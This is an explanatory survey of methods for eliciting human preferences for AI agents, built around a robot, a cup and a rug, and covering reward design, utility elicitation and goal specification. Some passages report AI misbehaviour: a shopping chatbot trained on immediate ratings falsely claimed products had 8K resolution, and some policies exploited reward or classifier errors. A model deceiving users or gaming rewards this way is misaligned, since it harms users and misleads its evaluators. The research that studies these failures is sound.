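# Kinds of questions for eliciting human preferences about agent behaviour

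## Six kinds of question about what an agent should do

An artificial agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a household robot, a self-driving car, or a language model that runs errands on a computer. It is up to people to decide what an agent should do, but few can write their wishes down as a formula, so researchers ask them questions. They can ask a person to define the state in which the agent should end, show or describe a whole course of action, state a task in words, judge a described outcome, predict what an intelligent agent would do, or rank several courses of action from best to worst. These six kinds of question yield different data, and an answer to one can leave open something that another would have settled.

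The person who answers is the *respondent*. The system that turns the answers into an estimate of what the respondent wants is the *learner*.

### A cup, a sink and a rug

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definitions. A *state* is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do there, such as a step to the left. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The sequence of states and actions from start to finish is a *trajectory*, and a short piece of it is a *segment*. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number, higher for what people want more. The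 *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and training pushes the agent towards the policy with the highest expected return. (Many systems count later rewards for somewhat less than earlier ones. The example below does not.)

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a kitchen to the sink, and a rug lies in the way. The robot earns 10 points for arriving, and loses 1 point for each step and w points for each rug tile it treads on. It can take four routes.

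| Route | Steps | Rug tiles | Return | Return if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 10 − 4 − 2w = 6 − 2w | 2 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 10 − 5 − w = 5 − w | 3 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 1 |

The best route depends on w. If the rug does not matter, w is 0 and the short cut A wins with a return of 6. At w = 1, routes A, B and C tie at 4. Above that, B is best. D never wins, because it is three steps longer than B and spares the rug no better. The learner has every number here except w, which it has to get from the respondent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a very similar grid, with a rug, the dirt on it and a goal, to illustrate many kinds of human feedback.

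### Why the designer does not simply write the reward function

A designer who never thought about the rug would write a reward function with no term for it. That is the same as setting w to 0, so the robot would drive straight across the rug. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, follow earlier work in calling such an omission an implicit statement of indifference. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot that encounters lava, which its designer never planned for. The robot's terrain predictor produces a meaningless reading, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive into the lava.

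Adding more terms does not obviously help, because every term needs a weight. A driving reward might cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's comfort and effects on everybody else on the road. Knox and colleagues checked what published driving rewards imply. For nine of them, they could compare the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The team also computed how often a car could crash before driving became worse than staying parked, and none of the nine limits was stricter than a rough estimate of a drunk teenager's crash rate. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where leniency about crashes is reasonable. Leniency can also have a practical purpose, since a heavy crash penalty early in training can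 teach a car never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, while keeping a record of the penalty a crash should truly carry.

People can design reward functions badly even for tasks much easier than driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour each with a tiny grid world. The agent in it should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and 53% of them submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Most had rated how good each state looked and forgotten that the agent adds the rewards up. One participant gave 0.3 for every step spent hungry but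 not thirsty, which seemed sensible, but the best policy under that reward function is to stand at the water and drink for ever.

The participants were mostly students, and the study covered only one small domain. A correct reward could be written in one line, giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Hand-written rewards can work where success is easy to state and count. Almost all participants still added extra incentives to speed up learning, although the available algorithms did not need them.

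Language models now write reward functions too. Usually, a model proposes reward code, the system trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that these rewards typically far surpass human-written ones, but it also documents high-scoring policies that behave badly. Nine policies for a walking or crawling humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, both of them authors, though the harm in the scratching case is clear without a larger panel. Part of the problem is the benchmark's reward, which automating the search for reward code does not fix.

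The alternative is to ask people, which has its own problems. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. But the respondent in the kitchen at least knows that she minds about the rug, and the designer's formula leaves that out until somebody asks her.

### One respondent, six questions

Suppose a penalty of 2 for a rug tile matches this respondent's preferences, though she has never thought of it as a number and could not give one if asked. The six questions might go as follows.

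| Kind of question | Wording | A possible answer | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a goal state | "In what state should the robot end?" | "With the cup in the sink." | A set of states |
| Show or describe a trajectory | "Show the robot how to do it, or describe every step." | She steers the robot along route B. | A sequence of states and actions |
| State a task | "What should the robot do?" | "Take the cup to the sink and stay off the rug." | A text |
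| Judge an outcome | "The cup reached the sink in five steps, and the robot trod on one rug tile. How good is that, from 0 to 10?" | "6." | A number |
| Predict an intelligent agent | "The robot is at the edge of the rug with the cup. What would an intelligent agent do next?" | "Turn left and go round." | A predicted action |
| Rank trajectories | "Put routes A, B, C and D in order, best first." | "B, C, A, D." | An order |

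A *goal state* is a state, or a set of states, in which the agent should end. It doesn't specify how the agent should get there. All four routes end with the cup in the sink, so her answer is true and useful but doesn't help in choosing between A and B. She could add "and the rug clean", but only if the robot's description of a state includes marks on the rug.

When a person shows or describes a trajectory, she specifies how to reach the outcome as well as the outcome itself. The trajectory is a *demonstration* if she produces it as an example of good behaviour, by steering the robot or doing the job herself. She can also describe the same sequence in words, step by step. Either way, she has to be able to work out a decent route, which is easy for kitchen tasks but hard for tasks such as flying a helicopter.

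A *task* is a statement, usually in words, of what the agent should do (the term has more than one formal definition). It may limit both the result and how the agent reaches it. Her sentence about the cup and the rug rules out A and C. It permits both B and the nine-step detour D, although she would find D silly. She did not mention speed because a person would not need to be told.

An *outcome* is what results from the agent's behaviour. Its description may include side effects, which are changes that the agent's instructions did not mention. The respondent only has to judge the outcome, not know how to bring it about. Her rating of 6 is on her own scale, while the return of route C is 3 when w is 2, so the learner has to find out how her ratings relate to returns before it can use them.

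Unlike the other questions, the prediction question concerns what an agent *would* do. The word "intelligent" does not specify the agent's goal, so the respondent has to assume one. If she imagines an agent that shares her feelings about the rug, she will predict that it goes round. If she imagines one that only wants to reach the sink quickly, she will predict that it goes straight across, and her answer will reveal nothing about w. A learner that uses predictions as evidence of her preferences has to know which agent she imagined or specify the agent in the question.

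To give a *ranking*, she needs to see at least two trajectories. A ranking of exactly two is a *comparison*. She doesn't have to be able to perform the trajectories or to have thought of them beforehand, but somebody has to supply them, and she can't choose B if nobody includes it.

A learner may therefore want more than one kind of answer. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for the feedback types it studies. Demonstrations constrain the reward only along the paths the expert took, comparisons give relative information about the alternatives on offer, and ratings sort trajectories into grades but don't record how strongly the person prefers one to another.

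### What sets the questions apart

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) offers the most useful way of sorting such answers. It draws nine dimensions from a survey of 141 papers, and four of them matter most here. Its classification covers goal specifications, demonstrations, outcome ratings and preferences between behaviours. It doesn't cover predictions or tasks described in words, so the rows for those two below extend its definitions.

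| Kind of question | Absolute or relative | Observed or hypothetical | Usual unit | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define a goal state | Absolute | Hypothetical | Single state | Describing |
| Show or describe a trajectory | Absolute | Hypothetical | Whole episode | Instructing |
| State a task | Absolute | Hypothetical | Behaviour in general | Instructing or describing |
| Judge an outcome | Absolute | Observed, if the agent produced it | Whole episode | Evaluating |
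| Predict an intelligent agent | Absolute | Hypothetical | Single action | No clear fit |
| Rank trajectories | Relative | Observed | Segment or whole episode | Evaluating |

An absolute answer judges one item by itself, while a relative answer compares two or more. Absolute answers rely on the respondent to be consistent, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, because the question doesn't define what a score of 6 means. If she scores route C on Monday and route B on Friday, she has to remember on Friday what her scores meant on Monday. A ranking avoids this problem because she judges the items against each other, but they have to be items she can sensibly compare.

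Whether feedback is observed or hypothetical depends on where the item came from. Metz and colleagues count feedback as observed when it concerns behaviour that the agent itself produced, and as hypothetical when the respondent imagines the item. In their household robot example, the owner may complain that the robot wet the carpet with the mop, which is observed feedback, or tell it that it should have walked round, which is hypothetical. A robot that always takes route A can collect complaints about A indefinitely without anybody mentioning B, whereas hypothetical answers can cover behaviour that the robot has never tried, including behaviour that it cannot carry out. An outcome that an interviewer made up is also hypothetical, even though the respondent reads it off a card instead of imagining it unaided.

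Questions also differ in how much behaviour they ask a person to judge, which can be a single state, a segment, a whole *episode* (one complete run of the task) or the agent's behaviour in general. If a person gives the whole of route C a low mark, the learner has to infer whether the rug tile or the fifth step was responsible. Marking every step would remove this ambiguity, but few people would tolerate doing so for long.

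Intent is harder to define. A respondent may evaluate how well the agent is doing, instruct it by communicating a desired behaviour or outcome, or describe by adding supplementary information. The notation of Metz and colleagues distinguishes evaluating from instructing more clearly than these definitions do. It represents a piece of feedback as a value paired with a target, which is a set of states and actions. A respondent who evaluates an observed route supplies only the value, because the target is already given. When she instructs by demonstrating a route, she supplies the target, and the learner assumes that its value is high, perhaps the highest.

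Goal states are hard to classify in this scheme. A goal state is surely a desired outcome, which would make it an instruction, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, an earlier version of the taxonomy, suggest treating it as descriptive feedback because it picks out desirable features of the world. Researchers disagree more plainly about natural language. The 2024 taxonomy classes it, along with gestures, as an implicit form of expression, because a learner needs a further model to turn words into a value. Kaufmann and colleagues class it as explicit, since the speaker means to give feedback. Both classifications are reasonable, so anyone comparing studies of "explicit feedback" should check which sense the researchers meant.

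The six kinds overlap. If the respondent ranks four photographs of the kitchen taken after the robot has finished, she is both ranking final states and judging outcomes. Metz and colleagues list such preferences between goals separately from goal specifications. "Take the cup to the sink" both states a task and defines a goal state. A task stated in enough detail becomes a description of a trajectory, and a prediction that covers every step has the same form as such a description.

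The form of the data does not always reveal which question produced it, so the learner needs the question as well as the answer. Suppose the record shows only "route B". If the respondent picked B from a list of four routes that included C, she turned down C, but if she steered the robot along B, she may never have noticed that C existed. Jeon and colleagues model both answers as approximately reward-maximising choices from a set of options, which is explicit in a comparison and implicit in a demonstration. When the set is implicit, the learner has to assume what the options were, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong value of w.

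## Judging described outcomes, from the 1940s

The respondent's rating of 6 out of 10 for route C has no fixed meaning. Decision theorists addressed this problem long before people began training robots. They ask the respondent to compare an outcome with a gamble, so that her number represents a risk she would accept.

### The standard gamble

The *standard gamble* comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It gives each outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more a person prefers the outcome. For the cup and the rug, the interview goes like this:

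1. The interviewer fixes the two ends of the scale. The best outcome, "delivered, rug clean", gets a utility of 1, and the worst, "not delivered", gets 0.
2. The interviewer offers the respondent a choice. She can have "delivered, rug dirty" for certain, or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p.
3. The interviewer changes p and asks again, until she finds the two options equally good.
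4. The utility of "delivered, rug dirty" is the value of p at that point, because the gamble has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If she is indifferent at p = 0.8, a delivery with a dirty rug has a utility of 0.8. The robot can use this number directly to choose between risky options, unlike a mark of 8 out of 10. Suppose the short cut always delivers the cup but always dirties the rug, while the detour keeps the rug clean but fails to deliver the cup one time in ten. The detour has an expected utility of 0.9 and the short cut 0.8, so the robot should take the detour. If the detour failed three times in ten, its expected utility would fall to 0.7 and the short cut would be better.

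*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical version of the gamble. The patient imagines a condition that limits her activities, and is asked whether she would take a pill that cures it with some probability and otherwise kills her painlessly. The interviewer repeats the question with different probabilities, then does the same for each of the other outcomes. People find the questions hard and make most of their mistakes close to the point of indifference, and the resulting utility depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities. The paper uses a model of prenatal testing with 108 outcomes, far too many for such an interview.

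### Asking only what the decision needs

Most of those questions are unnecessary. Boutilier (2002) points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that the utility of an outcome that cannot happen does not affect a decision, and that some of the remaining utilities matter too little to be worth asking about.

Chajewska and colleagues turned this into a procedure that starts with a probability distribution over the respondent's utilities, estimated from other people's answers. A program then picks the question with the highest *value of information*, which is the expected improvement in the decision from learning the answer. It stops when the expected loss from deciding with the current information falls below a threshold.

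In the example of the detour that fails one time in ten, suppose the robot knows nothing about the utility u of a dirty rug and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average is 0.5, so it would choose the detour, at 0.9. Asking whether u is above 0.5 has no value, because even a "yes" would raise the average only to 0.75, and the robot would still take the detour. If it asks whether u is above 0.9, there is a 0.1 chance of a "yes", which would raise the average to 0.95 and make the short cut better by 0.05. The value of that question is therefore 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. No other threshold does better here, and Chajewska and colleagues proved that, when the utilities are independent of each other, the best threshold always lies where two strategies tie. The respondent, whose u is 0.8, says no, and the robot takes the detour without learning the exact value of u.

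They tested the procedure on the utilities of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. The program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendations led to a utility loss of 0.01 to 0.04. With a stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. The thresholds in the questions were also far from the point of indifference (0.21 on average), which should make the questions easier. But the answers came from the women's stored utilities, so the test assumed that those utilities were correct.

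An agent that acts over many steps needs a reward for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, ask yes-or-no questions about whether a given reward is at least b. The interviewer can rephrase each question as a standard gamble, so the respondent need not think in numbers. The method needs only an upper and a lower bound for each reward, not a probability distribution over the respondent's preferences. The *regret* of a policy is the amount by which its return falls short of the best policy's. The learner picks the policy whose largest possible regret within the bounds is smallest.

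Suppose the rug penalty w in the kitchen is between 0 and 4, and the learner asks whether it is at least 2.

| Route | Largest regret before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Before the question, B is the safest choice. After the respondent says yes, B is certain to be the best route, although w could still be anything from 2 to 4. If she had said no, the learner would have switched to C as a hedge and perhaps asked again.

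Regan and Boutilier choose each question to target the rewards that most affect the current policy or the alternative that could beat it by the widest margin. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remaining. In a problem about sharing computing resources between servers, it asked about only 12% of the 900 state-action combinations.

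A program with a known reward function gave all the answers without error. A wrong "yes" would permanently rule out the true value. The paper leaves noisy answers to future work, along with the possibility that people might confuse a state's reward with its long-term value. For instance, they might rate the square next to the sink highly only because the job is nearly done there.

### When prices contradict choices

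Both procedures assume that the respondent has a utility for each outcome and that a careful question will reveal it. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) published evidence against this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They made up pairs of bets with roughly equal expected values. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced every bet separately. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should give it the higher price.

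Many did not. The percentages below, calculated from the proportions in the paper, are the share of choices of each bet that the same person's prices later contradicted.

| Experiment | People | Price asked for | Payoffs | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | Lowest to sell | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| II | 66 | Highest to buy | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
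| III | 14 | Lowest to sell | Real | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants (73%) reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet. Participants rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 out of 4 on average, so they were not indifferent between the bets. The third experiment was very small, but its result is hard to attribute to carelessness because the experimenter took each person through the choices and prices three times, reminded them of their earlier answers and played the bets for money. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

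Their explanation is that people who set a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough, while people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs of bets, the amounts to win affected people's prices but not their choices, and the amounts to lose affected their choices but not their prices.

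The effect does not depend on money or gambling. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic asked people about two road-safety programmes. One would hold annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other respondents did a *matching* task, in which they filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good. Someone who put the first programme's cost at $40 million, for example, must prefer the cheaper programme when the first costs $55 million. Only 4% of the matching answers favoured the programme that saved more lives.

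The standard gamble is a matching task, since the respondent adjusts a probability until she finds two options equally good. The preferences implied by her answers may therefore differ from the choices she would make, for reasons unrelated to the outcomes.

### Constructed preferences or noisy answers

Perhaps people often construct a preference when asked, rather than already having one. On this reading, the form of the question affects what they pay attention to. They focus on the money when asked for a price, and on the chance of winning anything when asked to choose. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask which answer reveals the true utility.

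People are also inconsistent when the question stays the same, and a learner can model this as random error. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe a 1951 experiment in which people considered the same gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. One participant always refused a gamble when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted it at 16 cents. At prizes in between, the participant sometimes accepted, and did so more often as the prize rose. This looks like a stable preference combined with random error. In some models, such error even produces preference reversals that mostly run in one direction.

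Loomes and Pogrebna tested this by estimating the value of each bet in two ways. They inferred it from many repeated choices between the bet and a sum of money, and they also asked the same people to state it directly. The reversals largely disappeared from the inferred values, and the few that remained were small. The reversals were as strong as ever in the stated values. People also stated higher values for every kind of bet than their choices implied.

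So the error models seem to work for choices but fail to reconcile choices with prices. A learner can average out the noise in repeated choices, but averaging more prices only gives it a more precise estimate of a number that still contradicts the choices. Loomes and Pogrebna also mention a conjecture, which has some experimental support, that reversals would run the other way if people stated probabilities instead of prices, as they do in a standard gamble. A learner that treats prices, probabilities and choices as interchangeable measures of one utility will therefore make errors that more data won't fix. People's ratings and rankings of language models' answers also disagree.

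### Choosing which behaviour to show

The prenatal model included a list of outcomes, but a robot that sees the world through a camera has no such list, so someone must choose what to show the respondent. The obvious source is the agent's own behaviour, which excludes anything the agent never tries.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces *ReQueST*, a method in which people judge synthesised behaviour. The learner first explores at random to build a model of how the world responds to its actions, then uses the model to generate trajectories that may never have happened. The respondent labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Each label stands for a fixed reward, so she never has to produce a number. A group of neural networks learns to predict her labels, and the agent uses the predicted rewards to plan its actions.

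To find a trajectory worth showing, the program maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). Here τ is the trajectory, J measures how useful a label for it would be, p is its probability under the model of the world, and λ sets how much realism counts. There are four versions of J, and each produces its own questions:

- The networks disagree about the trajectory as much as possible. Its label is then likely to change the reward model.
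- The predicted reward is as high as possible. If the respondent is unimpressed, she has caught an error that the agent would otherwise have exploited.
- The predicted reward is as low as possible. This yields examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary behaviour.
- The trajectory is as far as possible from everything she has already labelled. This helps early on, when the disagreement between the networks is not yet a reliable guide.

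In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues started the agent in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner during testing, with a trap between it and the goal. Methods that used only questions about behaviour from the training environment gathered no information about the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never fell in.

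The second kind of question was useful early in this task. The first examples showed the agent moving up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model wrongly predicted that going further in that direction would be even better. The program therefore generated a question about the far corner, and the simulated respondent labelled it neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

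ReQueST also did better than the same methods in a car-racing game and in recognising handwritten digits, where it was trained on 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4. The usefulness of each criterion varied between tasks. In the navigation task, performance fell only when the disagreement criterion was removed. In car racing, it fell most without the questions chosen for low predicted reward. Novelty helped with digit recognition at first but hindered it later.

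These tests favoured the method to some extent. Reddy and colleagues deliberately made the test conditions for navigation and digits differ from those in training. When they removed the difference, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. More importantly, every respondent was a program that looked up the correct label, so the experiments can't show how often a question would confuse a person. In car racing, the unrestricted search produced trajectories that a person could not have made sense of, and the team had to restrict it to ones that were feasible under the model.

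### Liking, wanting and approving

Even a respondent who understands the question may have conflicting preferences. A dieter can enjoy cake, reach for it and disapprove of eating it, and a single label would not show this conflict. One proposal is to collect three kinds of preference separately. *Liking* is the pleasure a person experiences, which a learner could estimate from facial expressions or a questionnaire. *Wanting* is the impulse that triggers an action, which the learner could infer from behaviour. *Approving* is what the person endorses on reflection, which the learner could measure by having them give a number to each state in a list of descriptions. The learner turns each kind of data into a reward function and puts all three on a common scale.

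It then has to combine them, and the choice of rule can change the decision. Suppose that eating the cake scores 90 for liking, 80 for wanting and 10 for approving, while leaving it scores 40, 40 and 70. Eating has the higher average, 60 to 50, so by that rule the dieter should eat the cake. Another rule squares each score's distance from 100 and adds up the results as a penalty, so a very low score counts heavily. Eating then has a penalty of 8,600 and leaving it 8,100, so the dieter should leave the cake. A rule that gives approval a veto could have the same result.

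The proposal, which came without any data, includes asking people how they would like their own preferences combined, though their answers would presumably depend on the wording too. A sceptic can also object that the proposal moves all the difficulty into the rule for combining preferences, which may have to be so complicated that the three categories no longer help much. The more modest use seems sounder to me than the more ambitious one only if the learner responds to a conflict by asking again.

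 If the dieter's face, actions and stated approval disagree, a household assistant can check with her before it buys the cake.

### Judging before the consequences are visible

A person's satisfaction in hindsight is one candidate for the preference that should overrule the others, but most training of language models doesn't use it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, evaluators judge a model's answers as soon as they have read them, before anybody has acted on the advice. If the answer is a recommendation, the evaluator has to predict how well it will turn out. The answer itself influences her prediction, so a model can get a better judgement by leading her to expect a better outcome.

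Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper can't and has to ask. In one example, she needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. A model trained on immediate judgements claimed that two of them did. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the shopper decides what to buy, a second model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator then judges the conversation. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it does not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot doesn't get a better judgement by misleading the shopper.

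A large language model played the shopper, the simulator and the evaluator for training, and generated 10,000 comparisons between conversations for each task. With immediate feedback, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell, whereas both rose with hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everybody rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

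| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned products) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Yet customers of the other chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

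People took part only in the test, not in the training, and read replies prepared in advance. Consequences are also easy to simulate in the shop, because a program could check whether a product has the feature without any evaluator. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. Their course-advising task has the same limit, because it is easy to check whether a course has the features a student asked for but much harder to simulate whether she will be glad she took it.

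## Defining goal states, from the 1970s

A respondent who defines a goal state describes the outcome she wants before the agent has done anything, whereas she can judge an outcome only after someone has produced or described it. Planning programs have used goal states since the early 1970s, when researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wanted a robot to push boxes.

### A goal as a list of facts

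*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a planner that represents the world as a set of facts in formal logic. For example, AT(B, b) means that box B is at location b. The instruction "Get Boxes B and C to Location a" becomes AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a), where ∧ means "and". Any plan that makes both facts true at the end is a solution.

Each action has a precondition, a list of facts that it makes false and a list of facts that it makes true. To push a box from m to n, the robot and the box must both be at m. After the push, the program deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n. It looks for a plan as follows:

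1. It tries to prove the goal from the facts that hold now.
2. If it fails, it looks for an action whose effects would allow the unfinished proof to continue.
3. The precondition of that action becomes a subgoal, and the program tries to prove that instead, looking for further actions if necessary.
4. When it can prove a precondition, it applies the action to its model of the world and returns to the goal that it was working on.

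In the kitchen, the goal would be AT(cup, sink). Driving over the rug would delete the fact CLEAN(rug). The planner would predict this damage but still accept the plan, because it can prove AT(cup, sink) without CLEAN(rug). All four routes satisfy the goal, so the respondent's answer still gives no information about w.

If she adds CLEAN(rug), B and D both still satisfy the goal, and the clean rug becomes an absolute condition. If B were blocked, the robot would have to take D, or a detour of 90 steps, even if she would rather have a mark on the rug than wait that long.

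### Soft goals and conditions on the way

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, addressed both problems. PDDL is the standard language of the international planning competitions, and their version lets a user put conditions on every state the plan passes through as well as on the last one. A condition can hold "at end", "always", "sometime" or "at most once", or come true "within" a number of steps.

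| Goal | Routes that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| At end, the cup is in the sink | A, B, C, D |
| At end, the cup is in the sink and the rug is clean | B, D |
| At end, the cup is in the sink; always, the rug is clean | B, D |
| The same, but with the cup in the sink within 6 steps | B |

The second and third goals would differ if the robot could wash the rug, because it could then take the shortcut, clean up and satisfy only the second goal.

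PDDL3 also has soft goals, which a plan may violate for a penalty. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, the penalty is 10 points if a truck is not always clean, 5 if a package does not end up in Paris or the truck is never clean, and 1 if the plan violates a third preference. A plan that violates the first and third preferences has a total penalty of 11, and one that violates the second and third has a total of 6, so the planner ranks the second plan higher. A user can add fuel or time to the same sum.

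The wording of a soft goal affects what the planner counts. Gerevini and Long point out that a single preference for every tourist to visit Paris is violated at most once, even if nobody goes. If each tourist has a separate preference, there is one violation for each tourist who doesn't go. The same choice matters for the rug. Suppose each step adds a penalty of 1 and each violation adds a penalty of 2.

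| Route | Cost with one preference for the whole rug | Cost with one preference per tile |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| D | 9 | 9 |

With one preference per tile, the planner ranks the routes B, C, A, D, as the respondent did. With a single preference for the whole rug, A and B tie, because once the robot has touched one tile, stepping on more adds no penalty.

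PDDL3 can express the respondent's preference exactly if somebody supplies the weight of 2. Gerevini and Long considered a qualitative approach to priorities before they settled on numerical weights. The weights are convenient for the planner, but choosing them gives the respondent the same problem as the designer of a reward function. Learners can also make weaker use of a goal state. Metz and colleagues suggest treating a partial goal state as a constraint on the reward model, which should then predict a higher reward where the features that the respondent described are present.

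### Photographs of success

A robot that sees through a camera has no list of facts to compare with a goal, but the respondent can give it photographs of the outcome she wants. A *classifier*, a program that sorts items into classes, then learns to estimate the probability that an image shows success. The robot uses the logarithm of that probability as its reward.

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) are attracted to this approach mainly because the respondent doesn't need to know how to do the task. But a classifier makes mistakes on images unlike any in its training data, and an agent that maximises the classifier's output will seek out those mistakes. The respondent could only prevent this by giving examples of failure from every part of the space of possible images.

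Their method, VICE, gets its examples of failure from the agent. It trains the classifier to tell the respondent's success images from the states the agent currently reaches, trains the agent on the new rewards, and then repeats both steps. If the agent finds a state that only looks like success, that state soon appears among the negative examples and its reward falls.

A photograph also doesn't show *when* the scene in it should hold. Fu and colleagues have the designer choose whether the event must happen at every step (as in balancing on a unicycle), at one particular time, or at least once. They expect the last option to be the most widely useful, but a robot that puts the cup in the sink and then takes it out again also satisfies it.

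VICE typically needs about 50,000 images, according to Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. Their method starts with far fewer and has the robot ask questions as it practises. At regular intervals, the robot shows the respondent one image from its recent experience and asks whether it counts as success. The classifier then learns from the answer.

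The robot always asks about the image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success. Singh and colleagues also tried the usual approach of asking about the image that the classifier is least sure of, but it did not work well. Most images show obvious failure and don't need a label. The robot also seeks out states that the classifier rates highly, so the errors it can exploit are false successes. Reddy and colleagues used the same reasoning when they asked people about behaviour with a high predicted reward.

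A real robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, place a book on a shelf and drape cloth over an object, with 25 to 75 questions per run and one to four hours of practice. It collected tens of thousands of images in a run, so the respondent labelled roughly one in a thousand. She judges an outcome when she answers yes or no, so the method combines two of the six kinds of question. Because she judges each image on its own, she will say yes even if the robot knocked something over on the way, as long as the camera no longer shows it.

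Photographs can also convey more than she intended. If the rug is clean in all of them, the classifier may learn that success requires a clean rug, which would happen to be useful. But if they were all taken in daylight, it may just as easily learn that success requires daylight.

### Correcting a goal in conversation

*Learning task goals interactively with visual demonstrations* (Kirk, Mininger and Laird, 2016) deals with this by having the robot state its guess. The robot, Rosie, has an arm fixed to a table and learns games and chores that involve coloured blocks. To teach a puzzle, the teacher arranges the blocks in their final positions. She can break the puzzle's rules to do this, so she doesn't have to solve it.

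Rosie then works out which facts about the arrangement matter. It considers only the kinds of fact that have come up in the lesson. It keeps those that are true now but were not at the start, and adds other facts about the objects in those facts. It describes the result in simple English, and the teacher corrects it by telling it to "ignore" or "attend to" something.

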